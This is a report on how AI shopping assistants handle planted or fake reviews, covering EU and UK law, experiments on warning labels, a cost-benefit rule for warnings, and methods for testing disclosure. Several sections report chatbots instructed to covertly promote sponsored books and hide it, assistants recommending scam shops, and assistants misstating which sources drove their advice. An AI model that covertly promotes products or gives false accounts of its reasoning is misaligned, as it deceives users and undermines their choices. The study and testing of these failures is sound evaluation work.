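On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms and search engines. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, each of the three services had reported at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have until January 2027 to meet additional obligations, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights.

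The designation may give regulators a way to address planted reviews. Commissioning false reviews is illegal in the EU, and the fundamental rights in question include a high level of consumer protection. OpenAI might therefore have to examine whether ChatGPT spreads such reviews and what the company could do about them. Independent auditors must check each year whether OpenAI meets its obligations.

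But one bad vacuum recommendation is hardly a systemic risk, and the law gives companies considerable choice in how to reduce the risks they find. OpenAI could give planted pages less weight without telling users, and still argue that it had dealt with the problem. Vermeulen and Lemoine (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026) expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

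Reddit's designation may affect assistants indirectly. Assistants often consult Reddit threads, so if Reddit removes more planted posts to meet its obligations, fewer will reach assistants' search results.

### Britain's duty to keep fake reviews out

British law requires more of those who publish reviews. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews and from publishing reviews in a misleading way. Publishers must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews, so a shop that doesn't check its reviews can't comply just by disclosing that. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

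These duties also cover "consumer review information", meaning information derived from or influenced by reviews, such as star averages and automatic summaries. The Tripadvisor summary that called a resort "spotless" would belong in this category, although that alone doesn't make it unlawful.

Because of this definition, the case for covering assistants is strongest under British law. ChatGPT's summary of what 400 buyers liked about vacuum model A is plainly derived from reviews. The Act also covers practices that promote another company's product, so it can apply to a developer that doesn't sell vacuums itself.

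A developer could reply that it doesn't promote a vacuum by answering a question about it, and that a private answer to one user isn't publication. It could also argue that an assistant can't reasonably be expected to find the same fakes as the shop, because it can't see the shop's order records. This last argument limits what the developer would have to do but doesn't show that it has no duty.

Even if the Act covers assistants, the duty to keep fake reviews out doesn't require them to tell users about the fakes they find. An assistant that ignored suspected fake reviews without saying so might comply better than one that relied on them and warned the user. As in the EU, a user who wanted to be told would have to rely on the separate ban on misleading omissions and show that the missing information was likely to change a decision.

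## How people respond to warnings, and when and how to give one

Even a warning that is justified in principle may not change what people buy. Only a few experiments have tested whether warnings affect shopping choices, so much of the evidence comes from studies of news, politics and personal advice.

### Two experiments with shopping choices

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the vacuum example. In February 2020, 10,000 British adults chose headphones, a dashboard camera or a cordless vacuum cleaner from a copy of Amazon. Each participant saw five products at the same price. Which? funded the research and had tested all the products, rating one a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy", but the page didn't show these ratings. Some participants received the product they chose, so they had a reason to choose well.

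One group saw only genuine reviews. For a second group, the researchers gave the worst product inflated star ratings, fake written reviews and a badge like "Amazon's Choice". A third group saw the same fakes under a banner that warned that some reviews might be fake and gave tips for spotting them.

| What participants saw | Chose the worst product | Chose the best product |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% |
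| Fake reviews, inflated stars and a badge | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| The same, with a warning banner | 18.9% | 23.9% |

The banner reduced the share who chose the worst product by 23%. It also recovered about 44% of the value buyers had lost to the fakes, measured by what fully informed people in a separate survey would pay for each product. But the banner only gave buyers a reason to distrust high ratings and did not show which product was good. Those it steered away from the worst product mostly switched to a mediocre one, and the share who chose the best one did not change significantly.

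Everyone who saw the banner also saw fake reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how many people a warning would drive away from a good product with honest reviews. The fakes were also fairly crude, with repeated phrases and several reviews from the same day. Sellers can now produce better ones with a language model.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a warning inside a chatbot. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a Kindle book to receive, and a fifth of the books were randomly designated as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, they reported whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those books that were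 sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
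| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Of these experiments, this one is the most like an adviser disclosing a conflict of interest, and the disclosure had little effect. It reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, though judging by the standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 12 points.

The two warnings may have differed in effect because the chatbot kept praising the sponsored books, whereas nothing on the copy of Amazon contradicted the banner. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and readers who ignored the labels lost little. Participants in the persuasion groups were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead.

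An assistant that counts four copied lists as four opinions and then adds a caveat would resemble this chatbot, because its answer would still contain the undeserved praise. A warning probably works better when the assistant has already discounted the doubtful sources, so that its advice doesn't contradict the warning.

### Labels in politics and personal advice

Other recent experiments test similar warnings on decisions that only resemble shopping. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group that saw no label, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included persuading them and hiding that aim,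 and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

Nearly all participants in the second group remembered the label, so they hadn't overlooked it. But at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they learned nothing new from the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on advertising in which disclosure changed people's responses mainly when it revealed an intention they hadn't recognised.

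A shopper often doesn't know that a machine wrote a "best vacuums" list, so they would at least learn something from a label. But the experiment suggests that people respond more to a source's purpose than to its origin, so "this site earns a commission on model A" might affect a buyer more than "this page is probably machine-generated". Warning about purpose is harder for an assistant, because it rarely knows who published a list or why, whereas the researchers knew the chatbot's instructions.

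A warning can also change what people think of an adviser without changing how much the adviser influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But these warnings didn't make participants significantly less sure that they were in the right, or significantly more willing to repair the relationship.

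A warning about product lists could well work better than one about flattery, because people may find flattery harder to discount than praise for a vacuum cleaner. But the result is still a reason to be cautious about the many studies that measure only whether a label lowers trust, since a warning doesn't help shoppers who rate a list as less credible and then buy the vacuum it recommends.

### Effects on honest sources

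Labels on machine-generated text usually make it seem less accurate, whether or not it is. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this in a large, nationally representative sample of British adults, though the labels had limited wider effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites earlier research in which labels lowered trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed AI had written the whole text. A label could likewise lower trust in a review by an honest owner who only used a chatbot to tidy it up.

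General warnings can cause similar harm. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes studies in which general notices about misinformation made accurate news seem less credible, and one in which a general warning didn't change how people rated false stories. The banner in the shopping experiment was also general, but it included practical tips and always appeared next to fakes. An assistant that showed such a banner with every answer would often show it when the sources were sound.

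Putting a warning on some items also makes people find the others more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. It persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). In an experiment reported in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on generated images made participants more receptive to false claims that came with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims that came with generated ones.

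If an assistant warns about four lists in an answer, the user may trust a fifth list more than it deserves. Similarly, after several answers with warnings, the user may take an answer without one as a guarantee.

People can also suspect honest writers whose work carries no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes research by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written reduced their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Product sources are nearly always such a mixture, so mentioning AI is likely to reduce shoppers' trust.

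Developers might worry that warnings would make users trust the assistant less. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, described in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. But those people were disclosing something about their own work, whereas the assistant would be reporting a weakness in someone else's, and its users already know that it is an AI. Users might trust it more for giving the warning. The experiments don't show which reaction is more common.

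### Why accurate aim matters

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured how people respond when an AI system expresses doubt about the right or wrong things. They showed 210 people recorded moves from a puzzle in which an AI system had to place the piece that a human described. When participants saw the system's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves.

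The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message, but expressed doubt only in messages about wrong moves. Participants now accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. Next, the researchers used the model's uncertainty to decide which messages should express doubt, though it was barely better than chance at identifying the model's mistakes. Participants deferred to these doubts but did not make better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed doubts can do more harm than good.

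Solving a puzzle differs from buying a product, but the contrast between well-aimed and badly aimed doubts is relevant to the choice between warning about lists and warning about single reviews. With the detector figures used earlier, a flag on one buyer's review could be wrong more often than right, so warnings based on such flags would resemble the badly aimed doubts. The assistant can directly observe that four lists share sentences, so a warning about the shared sentences would usually be well aimed.

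None of these experiments gave the same people warnings week after week. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as people get used to it, which is usually called warning fatigue. In the shopping experiment, fake reviews misled frequent Amazon users more easily than other people, but the banner worked about as well for them. This is only slightly reassuring about fatigue, because these users were familiar with online shopping but not with the banner.

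### When a warning is worth giving

An assistant can weigh these effects by comparing the expected benefit of a warning with its expected cost. It should warn the user if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × h

where p is the chance that the advice leans on unreliable sources, d is the chance that a warning then improves the user's choice, and L is the loss this avoids. On the other side, c is the cost of reading the warning and h is the harm it does if the sources were reliable after all. The cost of reading counts in full because the user pays it either way.

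The table applies the rule to a $180 vacuum cleaner and an $8 charging cable. All the values are invented. The vacuum is model A from the version of the example without a laboratory test, so the advice depends on the copied lists.

| | Vacuum cleaner | Cable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advice leans on unreliable sources (p) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a warning improves the choice (d) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
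| Loss avoided (L) | $60 | $4 |
| Cost of reading (c) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Harm of a false alarm (h) | $10 | $10 |
| Expected benefit | 0.9 × 0.3 × $60 = $16.20 | 0.5 × 0.3 × $4 = $0.60 |
| Expected cost | $0.50 + 0.1 × $10 = $1.50 | $0.50 + 0.5 × $10 = $5.50 |
| Decision | Warn | Don't warn |

The cost of a false alarm, h, is set at $10, more than the price of the $8 cable, because it includes harm to an honest seller and to the user's trust in later warnings. The exact figure hardly affects the decision, since the assistant should warn about the cable only if h is less than $0.20.

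Solving the rule for p gives the level of suspicion at which a warning becomes worthwhile:

p > (c + h) ÷ (d × L + h)

The threshold is 37.5% for the vacuum and 94% for the cable. It is 3.4% for a baby's cot if a bad choice counts as a loss of $1,000 and the other values stay the same. The same evidence about copied lists can therefore justify a warning about one product but not another.

In the original example, the assistant recommends model B because of the laboratory test, so the advice doesn't depend on the lists. If p is 0.05, a warning has an expected benefit of $0.90 and an expected cost of $10, so the assistant should recommend model B without one.

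### How far to trust the numbers

The shopping experiment gives a rough idea of realistic values for d and L. The banner led 23% of those who would have picked the worst product to pick another, so a d of 0.3 is slightly optimistic. In the separate survey, fully informed people would pay an average of £96 for the mediocre vacuums and £36 for the bad one. Avoiding the bad vacuum was worth about £60 to them, somewhat more than the $60 in the table. But the loss would be smaller if copied lists promoted an average vacuum, which they may also do.

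Changing one value at a time doesn't easily reverse the decision to warn about the vacuum. If only one value changes, the warning remains worthwhile as long as d is above 3%, L is above $6 or h is below $157. But several pessimistic values together can reverse the decision. If d is 9%, L is $20 and h is $30, the expected benefit is $1.62 and the expected cost is $3.50. A d of 9% is plausible, since the warning and labels in the e-book experiment reduced the choice of sponsored books by about 9%.

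The least certain value is h, because the shopping experiment didn't include a false alarm. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, provides indirect evidence. It combined data on sellers who bought reviews with a survey of shoppers' beliefs, and simulated how people would buy under different conditions. Most of the harm to shoppers came from bad purchases, and some came from general mistrust of ratings. This suggests that L usually matters more than h, but the mistrust in the study came from fake reviews, not from warnings about them.

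How much loss a warning prevents also depends on how the assistant has already weighed its sources. If it has given the copied lists the right weight, its recommendation is already the best it can make, and a warning can help only if the user then looks for better evidence or waits.

The rule doesn't account for warning fatigue when it is applied to one answer at a time. A 45-word warning takes about 12 seconds to read, which is worth roughly 7 cents at $20 an hour, so a c of $0.50 leaves about 43 cents for fatigue, which may be too little. If constant warnings about cables made users so inattentive that d for the vacuum fell from 0.3 to 0.1, each vacuum warning would be worth $5.40 instead of $16.20. The calculation for any single cable would not include that loss.

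### How to word the warning

An assistant could warn about the vacuum lists in very different ways. Here are a blanket caveat, an accusation and a specific statement:

- "Some online reviews may be AI-generated or unreliable. Please check important information."
- "The maker of model A has flooded the web with fake AI reviews."
- "I'd lean towards model A, but not strongly. Four of the five lists that rank it first share whole sentences and give no measurements, so I counted them as one weak source. An independent test of its suction and battery life would settle it."

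The blanket caveat is equally true of almost any product, so it gives the user no reason to treat this answer differently from the last one. It also casts doubt on honest reviews. A developer may still like it because it is easy to add and can't offend any particular seller.

The accusation is far more likely to change the user's mind, which makes it dangerous if it is wrong. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the chatbot's instructions, participants resisted its arguments and supported stronger penalties against the campaign behind it. Buyers might similarly punish the maker of model A, who may have had nothing to do with the lists.

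The specific statement is the best of these. It includes what the assistant saw, how that changed the advice and what evidence would resolve the doubt. The first part lets the user check the claim. The second shows that the assistant has already allowed for the problem, so the user doesn't discount model A twice. The third gives the user something to do, which the banner in the shopping experiment did only in a general way, and may help them find a good vacuum instead of just avoiding a bad one. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which compared wordings like these.

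The statement also leaves out the words "AI-generated", which readers tend to take as a judgment of the whole text. If the assistant has good evidence that a machine wrote the lists and the user wants to know, it can add that they "look machine-generated, though I can't be sure".

To limit the implied truth effect, the assistant can briefly describe the sources it didn't flag: "The fifth list looks independent, but its author doesn't mention any tests." A fixed warning badge would be worse in this respect, because users would soon take its absence as a sign that a source is reliable. The warning should also come directly after the recommendation, because someone who only wants a product name may never reach a note at the end.

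For a smaller doubt, one clause is enough, such as "though most of the lists that recommend it look copied". A clause is quicker to read than the full statement, so it can be worth including when the full statement isn't.

### When every source is suspect

Suppose a user asks about a new vacuum and the assistant finds only copied lists and a shop's own star rating. A warning is unlikely to be a false alarm, but it may not improve the user's choice much because there is no better source to consult.

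The shopping experiment suggests that only telling people to be suspicious steers them away from the suspicious product but doesn't lead them to the best one. The assistant should therefore also suggest what the user can do next: "I found no test or detailed owner's review of this vacuum. If you want something with better evidence, model B has been tested in a laboratory. If you still want this one, you could buy it from a shop with free returns."

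Some users would rather have just a recommendation, and refusing to give one may send them back to the same lists. If the assistant names a product, it should base the choice on facts it can check, such as weight, price and warranty, and say that these don't show how well the vacuum cleans. For a cot or a car seat, it should decline to choose until it finds better evidence.

### When the user wants one word

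A user might write, "Just tell me, A or B? One word." If the assistant has the laboratory test, it can answer just "B", but without the test, answering just "A" would leave the user unaware of how weak the evidence is.

The request raises the cost of a warning, because extra words annoy the user as well as take time. A very short warning is also less useful because it can't explain the problem. If c rises to $2 and d falls to 0.1, the expected benefit for the vacuum is $5.40 and the expected cost is $3, so the assistant should still answer something like "A, but the evidence is weak."

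This slightly breaks the user's instruction, but they asked for a short answer before finding out that the evidence was poor, and may care more about that than about five extra words. One could still object that adults may decide how much they want to know. If the user repeats the request after seeing the warning, the assistant should respect it. For the cable, it should just give the one word.

### When a shop tells its assistant to stay silent

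The shop that sells model A might run its own assistant and tell it not to discuss doubts about reviews. A shop can reasonably limit what its assistant talks about, and most customers don't expect a salesperson to list every weakness of the products.

But customers can't easily protect themselves when an assistant promotes products covertly. In the e-book experiment, chatbots instructed to hide the promotion were less persuasive, but their users still chose a sponsored book nearly twice as often as people who used the search page. The chatbot users' detection score fell to 9.5%. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, so customers couldn't rely on any of them to resist the instruction. Newer models might behave differently.

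A workable compromise is for the assistant to neither mention the reviews nor rely on them. If it suspects that many of them are fake, it could recommend a vacuum for its weight, price and battery capacity without adding that "buyers love it." If a customer asks whether the reviews are genuine, it shouldn't say yes. It could reply, "I can't assess reviews here, so you may want to look for an independent test."

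The shop may object that this reply reveals too much. Customers learn from it that there is a limit on what the assistant can discuss, but not that any review is fake, and they can then look elsewhere. The compromise isn't enough when the doubtful reviews conceal a danger. If the assistant has seen credible reports that model A's battery catches fire, it should mention them whatever the shop prefers.

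### When the assistant buys by itself

Some assistants can complete a purchase without asking the user to approve the product first. A warning in the final message then comes too late to improve the choice, though it may still help the user return the product.

The assistant's own judgement matters more here, and recent tests of it are discouraging. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which nine AI models made a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and paid for a plainly fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never did. Fake deals differ from planted lists, but an agent that falls for an obviously fake deal is unlikely to notice carefully written praise.

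An agent that refused every bargain would never buy a fake deal, but it would not be a good shopper. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports another test that month, in which Visa had AI agents buy products such as televisions and laptops. The agents failed nearly half the time, and Gemini and Muse agents did best. Agents may also encounter entirely fake shops. *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) reports that AI bots were accidentally sending shoppers to websites that scammers had created with AI.

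When an agent buys on its own, the user also loses the chance to check its choice first. Digital Commerce 360 reports that in a January 2026 survey of more than 1,000 American consumers, 93% said they double-check AI recommendations before they buy. The real share is probably much lower, since few people open the sources of an AI summary. But even occasional checks would catch some mistakes that an agent would otherwise make.

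When an assistant is buying for the user, asking before the purchase therefore serves the purpose of a warning. Suppose an unfamiliar shop has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, the user would notice half the time if asked, and the interruption costs $2. For a $180 vacuum, asking saves an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × $180 = $4.50, so the assistant should ask. For an $8 cable, it saves only $0.20, so the assistant should buy without asking, preferably from a familiar shop.

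An assistant that asked for approval before every purchase would defeat the point of delegating them, and users would soon approve everything without reading. Users could instead set limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of trusted shops. Within those limits, the assistant would buy without asking and then send a short note: "I bought model A, mainly based on one list. You can return it for free until December 20."

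## How the behaviour can be tested and trained

Two assistants might both doubt the four similar vacuum lists, one because the lists give no measurements and the other only because they sound like a chatbot. An assistant that reacts to style will also doubt an honest owner who let a chatbot tidy up a review, and will trust a false review that a person wrote. A developer can't tell from the vacuum example alone which kind of assistant they have, and training on such examples could produce either.

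### Separating style from falsehood

A tester can find out by asking the same question several times and changing only who wrote a source and whether it is true. Suppose the tester invents a vacuum cleaner, so that the assistant can't rely on memory, and decides that it runs for 22 minutes on a charge. A "best vacuums" list then comes in four versions:

| | True content | False content |
|---|---|---|
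| **A person wrote the list** | "The laboratory measured 22 minutes" | "The laboratory measured 60 minutes" |
| **A language model wrote the list** | The same fact in the model's words | The same falsehood in the model's words |

The other search results stay the same. They include the laboratory's own report, so that the assistant can discover the false claim without guessing. The tester also runs a control without the added list to measure how often the assistant doubts ordinary results.

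An assistant may rightly say nothing about a list that it has set aside, so the tester should also ask after each answer which sources it doubted. In these invented results, the figures show how often two assistants say they doubted the list:

| Assistant | Machine-generated and false | Machine-generated and true | Human-written and false | Human-written and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to style | 60% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
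| Reacts to falsehood | 60% | 10% | 55% | 5% |

On average, the assistant that reacts to style doubts machine-generated lists 50 percentage points more often than human-written ones, but false lists only 5 points more often than true ones. For the assistant that reacts to falsehood, the two differences are reversed. A simpler test with only false machine-generated lists and true human-written ones would not distinguish the two assistants, because both would doubt 60% of the false lists and 5% of the true ones.

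In many tests with planted pages, an assistant could do well just by distrusting the style of those pages. This is true of *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to write the unreliable pages planted among real search results. In *SearchGEO*, Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by editing out shared traces of style by hand.

The tester can create matching versions by having a person write each list and a language model rephrase it without changing any facts. The test needs several writers and several models, or the assistant might only be reacting to one writer's habits. The true lists should also credit the laboratory. If a list claimed "we tested 20 vacuums" without evidence, the assistant would have good reason to doubt it even though the run time was right, so the tester could not count that doubt as a mistake.

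### Scoring the warnings

Doubting the right sources is only part of the behaviour, since the assistant must also decide when to tell the user. A warning is due when the advice rests on unreliable sources. To create such cases, the tester can take away the laboratory report and leave mostly copied lists. Six scores then cover what matters to users and sellers:

| Score | What the tester measures | A bad result |
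|---|---|---|
| Warnings when due | The share of due cases in which the assistant gives a specific warning | It recommends model A and doesn't mention that the lists look copied |
| Warnings when not due | The share of all other cases in which it warns | It adds a caveat to advice that rests on a sound laboratory test |
| Honesty of the stated reason | Whether its explanation holds up when the sources change | It blames missing measurements but reacts only to the style |
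| Calibration | Its stated confidence against a laboratory ranking it has not seen | It is 95% sure and right 70% of the time |
| Over-rejection | The share of genuine products and honest sources it dismisses | It calls a new brand fake because few people have reviewed it |
| Quality of choices | What people buy after they read the answer | They read the warning and buy the worse vacuum anyway |

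Suppose a test has 400 questions and a warning is due in 100 of them. An assistant that warns in 70 of those 100 and in 60 of the other 300 has a warning rate of 70% when a warning is due and 20% when it isn't, a difference of 50 percentage points. Neither rate means much by itself, because an assistant that always warns and one that never warns would both have a difference of zero. Even with a difference of 50 points, only 70 of the first assistant's 130 warnings, or 54%, would be correct.

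Measuring the quality of choices requires human participants, because an assistant can do well on the other five scores without changing what anyone buys. The experiment with a copy of Amazon is a good model because it used products that Which? had already tested. A new version should include good products that have honest reviews but carry an unnecessary warning, which would finally show how much harm false alarms do.

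An average across models can hide over-rejection in one of them. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested six models with search results that were sometimes corrupted, and tried a "compare" instruction as a remedy. When the results were sound, the instruction lowered average accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9%. Almost all of this loss came from one Qwen model, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. None of the other five models changed by more than a percentage point.

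### Checking the reason the assistant gives

An assistant might say it recommends model A because of an owner's detailed review when it actually relied on the four lists. The tester can check this by removing all four lists at once and asking again. If the recommendation or the stated confidence changes, the answer depended on the lists, even if the assistant credited the review.

Assistants also change their recommendations for no apparent reason. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, about half of the suggested brands changed when the same question was asked twice, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). Suppose an assistant recommends model A in 70% of its answers with or without the lists. If the tester asks once with the lists and once without, the two answers will differ with a probability of

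2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%.

The tester would then wrongly conclude that the lists mattered. With 100 answers on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 13 percentage points, so a fall from 70% to 40% would be convincing.

Removing the lists leaves a shorter set of results, which might make the assistant more cautious, so it is better to replace them with neutral pages of similar length. The tester must also decide whether to let the assistant search again. Keeping the other results fixed shows how the assistant reads the pages. A test that allows new searches also captures cases where the lists lead the assistant to look for model A by name, but then other pages change too.

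The results can be compared with what the assistant told the user:

| | The assistant said it relied on the lists | The assistant did not say so |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice changes without the lists** | Honest disclosure | Hidden reliance |
| **Advice stays the same** | False account, though it may sound modest | Nothing to disclose |

Removing the lists shows whether they mattered, but not why the assistant doubted them. If it says it discounted them because they share sentences, the tester can reword three of them without changing the facts. The assistant should then discount them somewhat less. If it discounts them as much as before, the shared sentences were probably not the reason. This test is less conclusive than removal, because an assistant can have several sufficient reasons and mention only one.

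### What an automated grader can get wrong

A test that collects 100 answers to each of 400 questions would produce 40,000 answers. That is too many for people to read, so another language model usually grades them, and it can fail in several ways.

A grader that sees only the answer can't determine whether a warning was needed, and might mistake a blanket caveat for disclosure. It also needs the pages the assistant used and a specific question, such as whether the answer identifies the sources the assistant doubted and explains how they affected the advice. Even then, a grader may share the assistant's weaknesses, so if three planted pages misled the assistant, they may mislead the grader too. In SearchGEO, for example, models overrated the credibility of the answers they gave after being misled.

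Helpfulness scores have a similar problem. Dong and colleagues' grader rated how useful an answer appeared, explicitly not how accurate it was, so a fluent answer that recommended the wrong vacuum could get full marks.

High agreement with human graders can also be misleading. People agreed with the automated safety grader in *SafeSearch* more than 95% of the time, but that grader used a checklist of specific bad outcomes. Warnings may be much rarer than those outcomes. If only 5% of answers contain a proper warning, a grader that marks every answer as having no warning will still agree with people 95% of the time. The tester should therefore report agreement separately for answers with and without a warning.

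The most careful check among the recent benchmarks comes from Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They built 1,856 test examples, and a strong model confirmed the intended verdict for 1,718 of them. After two more models had assessed those 1,718, human experts read them and threw out 332 (about 19%) because they disagreed with the verdicts. A purely automated test of disclosure would therefore probably contain many wrong labels.

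### How often chatbots warn about risky shops

A September 2026 study measured warnings about risky websites, which are similar to doubtful sources. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, such as Lululemon and Birkenstock. Podqi counted a website as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or was an abandoned address that a scammer could take over.

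The Verge reported the results in November. As Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recounts, risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site:

- 57% recommended it as a place to shop
- 34% showed it without comment
- 9% warned the shopper away

Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. About 9% of these (roughly 610) contained a risky site, and only about 55 of those gave a warning. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers with a risky site. In one case, Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its products were authentic.

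The chatbots did worst on Podqi's questions about international delivery or a brand's regional websites, with a risky site in 16% of answers. Some answers included made-up regional shops for brands that had none. The overall share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, which may reflect improvements or just unstable search results.

Risky shops and machine-generated sources are different problems, because a scammer can write a fake shop's pages by hand and an honest shop can have a chatbot write its product descriptions. A user sent to a fake shop can also lose the whole purchase price, whereas a poor review usually leads to a mediocre product. Still, if chatbots rarely warn about fake shops, they are unlikely to warn reliably about copied lists, where the danger is smaller and harder to see.

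The 9% figure may make the chatbots look more careless than they are. Podqi counted only answers that included a risky site, which left out cases where a chatbot recognised a fake shop and didn't mention it. The reported results also don't show how often the chatbots warned about genuine shops, so a chatbot that warned about every shop would have looked excellent. Podqi used prepared questions instead of real purchases, and it benefits from alarming results because it sells brand protection.

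### What existing benchmarks score

*SafeSearch*, by Dong and colleagues, is a larger test of how assistants handle unreliable pages. It has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks, including misinformation and advertising. In each case, the user asked an innocent question, and the researchers added one unreliable page to the first set of real search results. The assistant could search again and ignore the unreliable page.

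The study included a case only if the page could mislead a baseline assistant and the same harm did not occur without the page. This rule would also be useful for product tests, because testers learn little from a planted list that would fool no assistant. The worst result came from GPT-4.1-mini, which gave the harmful answer in 90.5% of cases with one search method. That model is old, and GPT-5 did much better without becoming less helpful. Reminding assistants that pages might be unreliable offered only limited protection.

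Dong and colleagues also looked at ordinary search results, without planted pages. They classified 380 of 8,933 top results, or 4.3%, as content farms or similar low-quality sites. When they asked an assistant 1,000 health questions with and without search, search reversed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards riskier or unproven treatments.

*SafeSearch* scores safety by whether the harmful outcome appears in the answer. An assistant that ignored the planted page would pass whether or not it told the user. This is reasonable for a test of safety, but it can't show which assistants disclose their doubts.

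*SourceBench* (2026) grades the cited pages instead of the answer. It has 100 questions, 20 of them about shopping, and scores pages on criteria such as relevance and whether readers can verify the facts. An assistant could therefore score well by citing a laboratory test even if its recommendation came from copied lists that it didn't cite. This is a realistic problem because ChatGPT tends to consult lists without citing them.

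People can judge cited pages too. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed 187 answers based on web searches and flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of them. The answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and the experts flagged about 10% of all the sources. They flagged a source in only 6% of answers based on a curated collection, but they checked those sources only for whether they were up to date. Doubtful sources are therefore common even in answers about public services, though the 35% figure doesn't show that the answers were wrong or depended on those sources.

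In another kind of test, researchers tell the model how reliable a source is and check whether it follows the source's answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to sources described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. By its measure, the Gemma model it tested followed the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases at a stated reliability of 20% and in 58.6% at 90%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 7.4% and 9.6%. Gemma's response may be reasonable, since it makes sense to trust a source that is usually right. But a seller who writes "independently verified" on a planted list would have more influence over a model that takes such labels at face value.

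Zhao and colleagues come closest to scoring disclosure. Their grader examines the question, the retrieved documents and the answer in up to six steps:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited documents support it?
3. Do those documents go back to at least two independent origins?
4. Do the documents conflict, and if so, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer attribute the disagreement to particular sources or, if there is none, avoid overstating the consensus?
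6. If there is a conflict, does the answer weigh the sources' authority, date and consistency sensibly?

The score is the number of the step at which the answer fails, or 7 if it passes every step. Of 256 real answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, 33.2% cited several web addresses that went back to the same origin. All 256 had passed the company's check for correct answers, so a test of correctness alone would have missed the problem.

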